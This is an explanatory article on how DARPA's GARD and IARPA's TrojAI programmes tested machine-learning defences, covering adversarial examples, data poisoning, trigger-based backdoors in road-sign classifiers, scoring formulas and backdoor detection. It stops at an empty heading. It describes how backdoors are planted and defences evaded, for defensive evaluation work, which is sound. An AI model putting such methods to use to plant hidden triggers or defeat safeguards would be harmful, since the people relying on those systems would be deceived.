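# How defence research agencies organised adversarial machine learning evaluation

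## What is adversarial machine learning evaluation, and why did defence agencies take it up?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Adversarial evaluation means attacking such a system under stated rules and measuring how badly it then performs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the field to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Since about 2018, defence research bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Singapore and NATO have paid for such tests, run them or written their rules.

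### Three attacks on one classifier

A road-sign classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a road sign and outputs a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". Its developers train it on thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until the outputs match the labels. They then test it on held-out photographs, which were not used in training, and report the share it labels correctly.

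An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term and treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a classifier $f$, a photograph $x$ stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, then looks for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$ and every pixel value stays in that range. The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for photographs were too slight for a person to notice.

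Data poisoning happens earlier, while the classifier is still learning. The attacker slips bad photographs or false labels into the training set, and the developers unknowingly train the classifier on them. Crude poisoning is easy to catch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the data led a model to misclassify its target class 99% of the time. Testing that model on held-out data would have revealed the errors.

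A backdoor, or trojan, is built to survive that check. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Gu and colleagues built a US road-sign classifier that labelled stop signs correctly until someone stuck a yellow Post-it note on one, whereupon it output "speed limit". Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average, so a buyer who adapts a tainted model to a new job may inherit the taint. They planted this backdoor with poisoned data, but there are other ways in. As the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) points out, an attacker can also edit a model's weights directly. (TrojAI is the US intelligence community's programme for finding backdoors in finished models.)

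### What the attacker knows

A test result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, opened its programme on defences with a 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, which distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the full details of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A blind attacker has neither the model's details nor access to its outputs, and knows little about the system.

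White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but testers use them because they approximate the worst case. Black-box attackers have to work harder, but not always much harder. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

Blind attacks work because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. The attacker builds a stand-in model, makes adversarial examples that fool it, and uses them on the real target. When Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, images altered to defeat one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% in other models. The method is therefore unreliable, but still too serious a threat to ignore. DARPA concluded that hiding the model is not a sufficient defence on its own.

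The vocabulary varies somewhat between sources. NIST's catalogue uses "black-box" for attackers with no knowledge and adds a "gray-box" category for partial knowledge, so two reports of black-box robustness may describe different tests.

### Why a good test score says little about an attacker

Accuracy on held-out photographs estimates how often a classifier will err on similar photographs. It is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause errors, so it doesn't measure how the classifier will perform against an attacker who deliberately picks inputs it gets wrong.

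In experiments on digit recognition, small deliberate changes to the images caused more errors than heavy random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right when the images were deliberately altered by about one-sixteenth as much.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a little arithmetic. Take a very simple classifier that separates 3s from 7s by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, each in whichever direction pushes the total towards the wrong digit. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, the total shifts by

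$$\epsilon \, m \, n.$$

Each change is small, but all of them shift the classifier's output in the same direction, and $n$ is large. For an image of 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the total shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size raises some pixels and lowers others, so its effects cancel on average. Their 3-versus-7 classifier had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked digits that a person could still read.

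A backdoor makes the problem worse because the attacker can plan around the buyer's test. Gu and colleagues model a customer who accepts an outsourced classifier only if its held-out accuracy reaches some target. The attacker therefore trains a model that meets the target but misclassifies inputs with a trigger, such as a Post-it note on a stop sign. A larger held-out set will not help unless it includes inputs with the trigger.

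The obvious remedy is to measure accuracy under attack. For changes up to size $\epsilon$, the quantity a tester would like to know is

$$\Pr\big[f(x+r)=y \ \text{ for every } r \text{ with } \|r\|\le \epsilon\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The trouble lies in the word "every". A real attack tries some changes and not others, so the accuracy a tester records is an upper limit on the true figure, and a feeble attack makes a feeble defence look strong.

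A defence that beats one attack may fail against the next. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples and cut its error rate under their fast, one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, notes that vision models trained against weak or fixed attacks failed quickly once attackers adapted. Models held up better when developers searched for the most damaging input changes throughout training, but only against the kind of change they had searched for.

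Some defences looked sound only because they disrupted the attacks used to test them. White-box attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. A defence that scrambles the gradient can stall the attack even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect, which a better-designed attack can get round. Vassilev and colleagues list two further studies, one of which bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and the other thirteen published defences. Mathematical guarantees avoid the problem, but the ones available cover only some inputs and only changes up to a certain size.

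Whoever evaluates a machine learning defence has to attack it as an adversary would, and preferably has no stake in its success. Much of what defence agencies later organised was meant to provide such evaluators.

### Red teams, benchmarks and operational tests

Armed forces already had a tradition of assigning people to play the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the Prussian army's tabletop war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

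Red teaming has always included more than games. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Pentagon's outside advisers, counted devil's advocates and independent review boards as red teams alongside surrogate enemies. Its best example was a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme and reported to a senior official outside that programme's management. Elsewhere the board's chairman judged the Pentagon's record "mixed at best". Some red teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy, some were too far removed from decisions to influence them, and some assumed the enemy would think as their own side did.

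By 2018 outside researchers were proposing red teaming for AI as well. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended it for AI in general and asked what could be learned from earlier exercises.

Red teaming differs from benchmarks and operational tests, though the three share much of their vocabulary. Suppose the road-sign classifier goes into a driverless supply truck. For a benchmark, a laboratory runs the classifier on a fixed set of altered photographs and reports a percentage. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare classifiers, but it covers only the attacks its designers thought to include. A red team gets the truck and some time to look for ways to make it fail. It might put stickers on a sign, or ignore the classifier and corrupt the map. It may find a failure that no benchmark contains, though it can seldom say how often that failure would occur. In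 an operational test, ordinary soldiers operate the complete truck in conditions close to those of real use, and testers judge whether it does its job.

The methods can overlap. Under the Pentagon's 2014 cybersecurity procedures, the agency running an operational test should have a red team certified by the National Security Agency attack the system. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the meaning of "red teaming" has narrowed in AI, and that most of it now tests a single model and leaves out the people and equipment around it.

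### Four kinds of body

The organisations involved are easy to confuse, since nearly all of them have "defence" and "research" somewhere in their descriptions.

- DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, fund outside research. They publish a call, choose universities and companies (the "performers") and pay them for a few years. One GARD award, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, went to a team at the University of Maryland. Other contractors or laboratories may do the testing: IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four test partners, NIST among them, separately from the performers.
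- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) and Singapore's DSO National Laboratories are government laboratories. They employ scientists who do research and advise their ministries, though they also commission work from outside.
- Test offices examine what a ministry buys. In the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work. The office's business is whether a particular system works, and inventing a better defence is somebody else's job.
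- NATO's research groups bring together specialists from member countries, who pool work that their own governments largely pay for.

A funder can therefore run an excellent benchmark that no weapon has to pass. The test office can examine only what a programme submits to it.

### The reasons the agencies gave

When DARPA announced GARD in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its first argument was that the whole field had, in programme manager Hava Siegelmann's words, "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML platforms". The announcement cited a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a classifier took it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although any driver would still have recognised it.

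In its call for proposals, DARPA also criticised the research itself. It believed defenders were losing an arms race with attackers because each new defence addressed one particular attack and researchers measured robustness in simplistic ways. DARPA also cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks might be inevitable, work that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) has since extended. The agency therefore asked for general defences and a new testbed to try them in.

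IARPA and the Army Research Office worried about the AI supply chain. Modern training sets are too large to clean, and many users adapt a model published online by a stranger or buy one from a vendor. TrojAI therefore assumed a customer who had the finished model but could not see how it was made. IARPA gave the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but has a backdoor that makes it label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

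*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for NATO readers by a West Point mathematician, explains why the problem is a military one. In war, the enemy has the time and ability to prepare carefully computed attacks, which one might hope would be rare in ordinary life. Armies also most want to send machines into places where the enemy controls the surroundings, and the enemy can fool those machines without breaking into a computer. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) reported that a group at MIT had made a model turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from every angle. One of its makers, Anish Athalye, had asked people in industry whether such attacks worried them, and almost all said no, so there was a case for public funding if companies would not pay for the work.

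These were arguments for starting a programme, and their examples were a demonstration by researchers (the stop sign) and a hypothetical (the soldier's patch). Evidence from real attackers, most of it civilian, shows simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 images as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, without any optimisation. This doesn't refute the agencies' case, since a state has more resources than a phishing gang, but in 2019 they were preparing for a threat they mostly inferred from laboratory work.

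### From the first findings to 2026

The main US programmes, and the research that prompted them, came in this order:

- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Biggio and colleagues, showed how to compute adversarial examples with gradients.
- 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues published their fast attack.
- 2017: Gu and colleagues demonstrated backdoors in road-sign classifiers.
- 2018: *Obfuscated Gradients* undercut most of the newest defences. IARPA announced TrojAI in December, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019); the programme's own final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the first announcement in February 2019.
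- 2019: DARPA issued the GARD call in February, and the Army Research Office issued the TrojAI call in May.
- 2020: Work on TrojAI began.
- 2021: In December DARPA (2021) released GARD's testbed, data sets and tools to the public.
- 2022: IARPA extended TrojAI from finding backdoors to removing them.
- 2023: Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, civilian bodies that test advanced models.
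- 2025: Staff of both institutes co-wrote NIST's catalogue of attacks. DARPA opened SABER, a programme for red-teaming AI in battlefield systems.
- 2026: IARPA's final report on TrojAI appeared in January.

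## How did DARPA test defences against attack?

GARD, DARPA's programme on defences against adversarial attack, used separate teams to build defences and to test them. In its call for proposals, DARPA planned 48 months of work from December 2019, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Some teams would develop defences, the theory behind them, or both. Another team would build the testbed, the software that attacks a defended model and records how it performs. No organisation could hold contracts for both kinds of work, because DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the results objective.

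A Government Evaluator, whom DARPA chose separately, would write the test scenarios and run the evaluations. DARPA does not name the evaluator in its public accounts of GARD. When it released the programme's tools in 2021, it credited the datasets and scenarios to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, so MITRE was probably the evaluator.

The separation was incomplete, because DARPA invited every team to discuss the scenarios and promised "ample notice" before each evaluation. Defence builders therefore knew roughly what was coming. That is reasonable in a research programme, where the point is to learn, but it makes the tests easier than an enemy attack without warning.

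Hava Siegelmann launched GARD but left DARPA unexpectedly. Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor from Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began. About two years into the work, he told Federal News Network that 13 performers were involved. Intel led one of the defence teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology. Two Six Technologies, a contractor in Virginia, built the testbed, Armory.

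### Published attacks and civilian data

GARD relied entirely on attacks that had already been published, and DARPA ruled that inventing new ones was out of scope for the teams it funded. The testbed team had to add new attacks as they appeared in the literature and adapt them to the scenarios, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one. Draper told Federal News Network that the theorists' work was meant to cover attacks nobody had thought of yet.

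It is unclear what the rule allows when a tester uses an old method against a new defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers broke thirteen published defences, all of which had passed their inventors' own evaluations. For each defence, the researchers read the original paper, looked for reasons it might still fail, and designed an attack around those weaknesses. A tester who could only replay attacks from the literature might have passed many of the defences again. Armory's documentation lists adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the specific defence, for speaker identification and image classification, so GARD's testers seem to have interpreted the rule broadly.

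DARPA also excluded military systems and datasets, on the grounds that GARD was basic research. It ruled out data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and methods that only detected attacks. In January 2022 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* reported that a related programme would address the military more specifically. The gap remained when DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) introduced SABER and said that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratory conditions.

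### From printed patches to green screens

The tests were supposed to get harder with each phase. Phase 1 used a single camera or microphone. Phase 2 added multiple sensors, backdoors and stronger black-box attacks, and phase 3 combined different types of sensor and gave attackers white-box knowledge. Every defence team had to protect still images and their choice of sound, video or both. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world.

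Armory's *Scenarios* describes ten tests of finished models and five of models trained on poisoned data. In one, the attacker tries to make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence as its opposite, with as few words changed in the transcript as possible. In another, a classifier combines radar with optical images, and the attacker can tamper with only one of the two. Several take place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the attacker tries to make a program lose track of pedestrians. Others use overhead imagery, which was probably as close to military work as GARD's rules allowed.

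Many of the scenarios use adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to make a machine misread it. *APRICOT* (2019) introduced a collection of 1,011 photographs of such patches, taken indoors and outdoors, with patches of different sizes at different angles and in different light. Each patch is designed to make an object detector (a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture) report one of ten kinds of object that isn't there. *APRICOT* also trained detectors to find the patches themselves, using ordinary photographs with patches pasted on digitally, but these detectors sometimes flagged harmless objects.

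APRICOT is limited as a test because its patches were computed and printed before any new defence existed. Doing well on its photographs therefore shows only that a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

GARD's testers got round this in a second collection, Dynamic APRICOT. They photographed blank green boards in 15 scenes, varying the shape of the board and the distance, height and angle of the camera, and recorded the lighting. Without taking new photographs, a tester can compute a new patch against whatever defence is being tested and digitally place it over the green area, adjusting the lighting so that the patch looks printed. The CARLA scenarios use the same method.

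### How GARD scored a defence

Four measurements go into the scores. $N$ is the model's accuracy with no attack. $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with a baseline defence (an existing method), and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new defence. DARPA combined them into the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

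$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, so 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. DIBD compares the new defence with the baseline, so a DIBD of 2 means the new defence recovers twice as much accuracy as the baseline.

Suppose a road-sign classifier gets 90% of signs right normally and 10% under attack. The baseline defence raises that 10% to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 58%. The attack cost 80 percentage points, of which the new defence recovers 48 and the baseline 30. That gives

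$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{0.58-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.6, \qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{0.58-0.10}{0.40-0.10}=1.6.$$

DARPA also listed auxiliary measures and warned that one of them, $N-M$, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". $N-M$ is the accuracy still lost once the defence is in place. If a weak attack only lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, a defence that does nothing leaves a gap of five points and looks excellent. Its DFOM would be zero, so the main score cannot be gamed in this way.

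Both main scores can be misleadingly high if the attack ignores the defence. Suppose the testers in the road-sign example redesign their attack around the new defence, and accuracy drops from 58% to 20%. DFOM then falls from 0.6 to 0.125, and DIBD falls to 0.33, meaning the new defence recovers a third as much lost accuracy as the baseline did against the original attack.

DARPA set these targets for the end of each phase:

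| Phase | Images (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

Scores vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA asked for histograms and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. It presumably meant that nine samples in ten should reach the target, although the wording could also mean that only the best tenth had to. It also planned to consider factors such as computing time and energy use, since a defence might beat its target but take too much time or energy to run.

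The target in the last row is very ambitious. Defences were meant to undo 95% of the damage in a phase that introduced white-box attackers. Siegelmann had already expressed a similar ambition in 2019, when DARPA quoted her as wanting machine learning that was "incapable of being deceived".

### What a weak baseline does to the score

The leap from 10 to 100 in the sound and video targets looks like a demand for far better defences. Mostly it is a bet that the baseline will be bad. The two scores have the same numerator, so

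$$\text{DIBD}=\text{DFOM}\times\frac{N-P}{B-P}.$$

A defended model under attack will rarely be more accurate than the original model when nobody is attacking it. If $M$ cannot exceed $N$, DFOM cannot exceed 1, and the highest possible DIBD is

$$\frac{N-P}{B-P}.$$

A perfect defence in the road-sign example would score $0.80/0.30$, or about 2.7, and so would miss the phase 3 image target of 3. The baseline recovers more than a third of the lost accuracy, so no defence could recover three times as much. Similarly, a DIBD of 100 is possible only where the baseline recovers at most 1% of the loss. On the road signs, the baseline could score no more than 10.8%, compared with 10% for no defence.

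A poor baseline has the opposite effect. If the new defence stays at 58% but is compared with a baseline that reaches only 15%, DIBD rises from 1.6 to 9.6, even though the new defence has not improved.

DARPA had some reason to expect poor baselines for sound and video. It noted in the call that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system, or a defence against one, and that most video methods treated each frame as a still image. But it recommended DIBD as the better score for comparing scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline would account for how hard each one was to defend. The score can do this only if the baseline is about equally good in every scenario.

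DARPA named the "Madry defence", which trains a model on worst-case changes to its inputs, as an example of a baseline. It was among the strongest methods available in 2019. Armory's documentation mostly lists a much simpler defence, compression: JPEG for images, MP3 for speech recognition and video compression for film. Compression discards fine detail, which may remove an attacker's faint alterations, but it can do little about a bold pattern printed on a board.

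The testbed team implemented the baselines, so defence builders couldn't choose weak ones to make their own defences look better. But a neutral team can still choose a weak baseline such as compression, perhaps because it is quick to run and works on any model.

The poisoning tests had better reference points. Besides published defences, Armory included a "random filter", which discards training examples at random, and a "perfect filter", which discards exactly the poisoned ones. These give a floor and a ceiling for judging a new defence, and neither depends on how good earlier defences were.

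### The results DARPA's testers published

The testbed team published its baseline scores, which show how much a new defence could improve on them. Each scenario uses its own measure instead of accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of this table shows the results of the formula above.

| Test | No attack ($N$) | Attack, no defence ($P$) | Attack, baseline ($B$) | Highest possible DIBD |
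|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes with depth, weaker patch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Street scenes with depth, stronger patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| Tracking one pedestrian, development videos | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| Tracking one pedestrian, test videos | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 18.5 |
| Objects seen from above, small patch | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.139 | none |
| Tracking several pedestrians | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | none |

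The street scenes come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*. The weaker patch was a poor test of defences. It did so little damage, and compression repaired so much of that damage, that even a perfect defence would have missed the phase 1 target of 1.3.

In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a perfect defence would score about 8 on the twenty development videos and about 18 on the twenty test videos. It would therefore miss the phase 2 video target of 10 on the development videos and meet it on the test videos. It could not reach the target of 100 on either set. These limits are approximate because they are calculated by dividing by differences of 0.05 and 0.02 between rounded figures, and with divisors that small, rounding can change the result substantially.

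DIBD is misleading when the baseline defence does harm, and undefined when it has no effect. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) reports that compression left the detector worse off than no defence in four of the six attacks tested on overhead images. A perfect defence against the small patch in the table would have a DIBD of about −47. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* reports that compression without an attack cut the score for tracking several pedestrians from 0.55 to 0.42, a bigger loss than the attack caused without compression. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the strongest attack on the green-screen photographs succeeded 99% of the time with or without the baseline, so calculating DIBD would require dividing by zero.

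The testers also published no defended scores for the stronger patch attack on several tests, because the attack follows the gradient through the whole system, including any defence, and their version of JPEG compression, the baseline defence, didn't let it do that. The missing scores cover some of the most damaging attacks in the collection. On street scenes without depth data, the attack cut the undefended detector's score from 0.79 to 0.38, and on overhead scenes it cut the score from 0.65 to 0.05.

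An early test avoided the gradient problem by using a weaker attack. According to Armory's older documentation, the testers computed adversarial examples against an undefended image classifier, then showed them to the same classifier with JPEG compression added. The classifier with compression correctly labelled 92% of clean images, 40% of those with an added noise pattern and 21% of those with a patch. An attacker who knew about the compression could presumably have caused more errors.

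All these figures are for baselines. DARPA appears never to have published a DFOM or DIBD score for a defence that GARD funded, or to have said how many of these defences withstood attacks adapted to them. Individual teams' papers may contain scores, but there is no public tally, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme met its targets. The testing clearly went ahead. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* includes a version of Armory labelled "for Eval 7", and DARPA's original schedule had seven reviews before the final delivery.

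Officials have spoken in general terms. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in 2024 that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Defences described this way could still fail often, because the term means only that they are the best available.

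Draper was more reserved in a 2023 interview, Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He didn't think any single defence would stay perfect forever, and expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. He also said that practice was ahead of theory. Nobody could yet say how secure a defended model was in the way that cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds. This matters because GARD's tests covered only known attacks, and theory was supposed to cover the others.

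### The tools and what became of them

GARD's clearest achievement is a set of free tools. Draper wanted outsiders to be able to attack the defences, as they do in cryptography.

Armory runs the tests from a configuration file, in which the user specifies the model, data, attack and defence, and saves the scores. To test a different attack, the user changes the file and runs Armory again. Draper intended Armory for test and evaluation groups, including those checking a system that their organisation had bought.

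The attacks and defences come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM developed before GARD and the programme expanded. Developers can use ART to attack their own models and to add defences. Because everything in it has a standard format, a new defence can reach every user quickly.

The training material, which came from Google Research, includes "test dummies", defences that represent common ideas and are known to be broken. Researchers practise by working out how to break them. Google researchers also helped to develop new defences, according to Turek, so building and testing weren't kept separate throughout the programme.

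The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025. DARPA gave some of the programme's tools and defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was founded in 2022 to spread AI through the armed forces and could adapt them for military use. How much that office has used them is not public. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also knew about the tools, since its web page *GARD* (2022) describes the programme and links to its software. The page is not evidence that any weapon was tested with Armory.

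Civilian researchers have used the APRICOT photographs. *PAD* (2024) tested a method for finding and removing patches on the dataset and compared it with earlier defences. One of these, which had been trained on APRICOT data, did slightly better, with an attack success rate 0.1 percentage points lower. Because the patches were printed years earlier, the comparison cannot show how well any of these defences would work against an attacker who had studied them.

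Draper expected IBM to maintain ART once the funding stopped, and Two Six to maintain Armory. ART now belongs to the LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects. The original Armory has been retired. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page of statistics on the software, recorded no changes to the code in the year before its last count. In a notice, Two Six reserves the old version for GARD's performers and directs everyone else to a successor, which Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists as a Python library for the same kind of evaluation.

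## How did IARPA and NIST test for hidden backdoors?

GARD dealt with attackers who tamper with the data given to a model, while TrojAI dealt with attackers who plant a backdoor in the model before a buyer receives it. When work began in 2020, the research teams only had to detect these backdoors. IARPA later added the task of removing them, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical.

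The main source is the January 2026 final report by Reese and colleagues, which gives scores for most rounds. DARPA has published nothing comparable for GARD. However, the research teams wrote the report's chapters on their own detectors, so those chapters deserve more caution than the test teams' experiments.

### Who did what

IARPA set the goals and paid for the work. It lists four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the non-profit SRI International. They built the detectors with help from universities such as Purdue and Indiana. Four other organisations tested them: NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST ran the test server and the leaderboard, and worked with staff from Johns Hopkins and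 the SEI to study why detectors failed.

The programme focused on backdoors hidden in a model's weights. It left out those built into a model's structure, because a buyer can find them by comparing the structure with the published design. It also did little work on searching training data for poisoned examples, since the buyer in this scenario never sees that data.

### One round, from training to leaderboard

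TrojAI ran more than two dozen rounds between 2020 and 2024, each on one kind of model. The early rounds used traffic signs. The test team planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. It pasted signs onto street photographs, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs and changed the labels for those signs.

The team could make a backdoor harder to find by making it more selective. It put the same polygon on other kinds of sign but left their labels correct, so the model learned to misread only stop signs, for example. Anyone who tested the polygon on a different sign would see nothing wrong. Some triggers worked only in one colour or position, and others tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter.

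About half the models in the programme had no backdoor. The test team set a minimum accuracy for all models, because a badly trained model may consistently misread the same sign, which can make it look backdoored. The team also trained models to resist ordinary adversarial examples, so that any harmful patch a detector found was more likely to be a planted one. The team produced 19,264 models for the rounds and another 28,235 that were either surplus or not good enough.

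It then divided each round's models into three sets. In June 2020 it published 1,000 models, labelled as clean or backdoored, for teams to develop their detectors on. It kept 100 more as a test set and another 100 as a holdout set, both on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors to run there and never saw the models that decided their scores, a method called testing on sequestered data. Later rounds published far fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because real buyers rarely have hundreds of labelled examples.

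To enter, a team packed its detector and all the software it needed into one file and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files every ten minutes. It copied the detector to a virtual machine, cut the network connection and ran the detector on the test models. For each model, the detector had to output the probability that the model contained a backdoor. The server scored these probabilities against the answers and posted the result on a public web page. About 12 hours later, the team could try again.

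IARPA wanted detectors that worked without human help, so the teams did not receive the test models, which people could have examined by hand. Sending the models out would have been simpler, since research software often needs its author's help to run. A team that keeps adjusting and resubmitting its detector can gradually tune it to the test set, so NIST also ran detectors on a holdout set of models to check whether they scored as well.

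### Scoring a detector

The main measure was at first cross-entropy loss. If $p_i$ is the probability the detector gives for model $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, then for $N$ models

$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The leaderboard also showed the Brier score, which is the average of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, and the ROC-AUC (AUC). *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) explains the AUC as the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

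Suppose a detector scores four models, two backdoored and two clean. It gives the backdoored models 0.9 and 0.6, and one of the clean models 0.2. The table shows how the three measures change with the score it gives the other clean model.

| Answer for the last clean model | Cross-entropy | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1.94 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

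The detector makes the same mistake in the last two rows, but its cross-entropy doubles because it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. Performers soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them. This improved their scores but didn't find any more backdoors, so the programme switched to AUC as its main measure.

AUC only measures how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer with a single model needs a yes or a no, and so has to choose a cut-off. The reliability of an alarm also depends on the share of models that have backdoors. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine alarms in ten are correct when half the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI. When one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The real share may be lower still, since Reese and colleagues report that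 TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attacks in models from public repositories.

### Reading the weights

The research teams settled on two ways of finding backdoors. One of these, weight analysis, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. Software summarises each layer's weights, for example by their largest value, average and spread, and an ordinary classifier learns from labelled models which patterns are associated with a backdoor.

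A team at the University of California, San Diego, explained why a backdoor might leave such a pattern. The last layer of a typical classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger can turn any input into "speed limit", the "speed limit" row has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others. Large positive weights build up in that row, and a standard outlier test can detect the row.

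The method is fast. ICSI's detector processed all the test models in nine to fifty minutes in six of the seven rounds for which the final report gives times. But the method needs labelled models to learn from, and it returns only a probability, without indicating what the trigger might be. It also works less well on larger models, because a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

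The arbitrary order of neurons in a network also makes backdoors harder to detect, because two models can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. Models adapted from the same original model mostly keep its order, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. That doesn't work for models trained from scratch. On one set of digit classifiers, a simple weight detector had an AUC of 0.54, little better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC to 0.87.

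### Reconstructing the trigger

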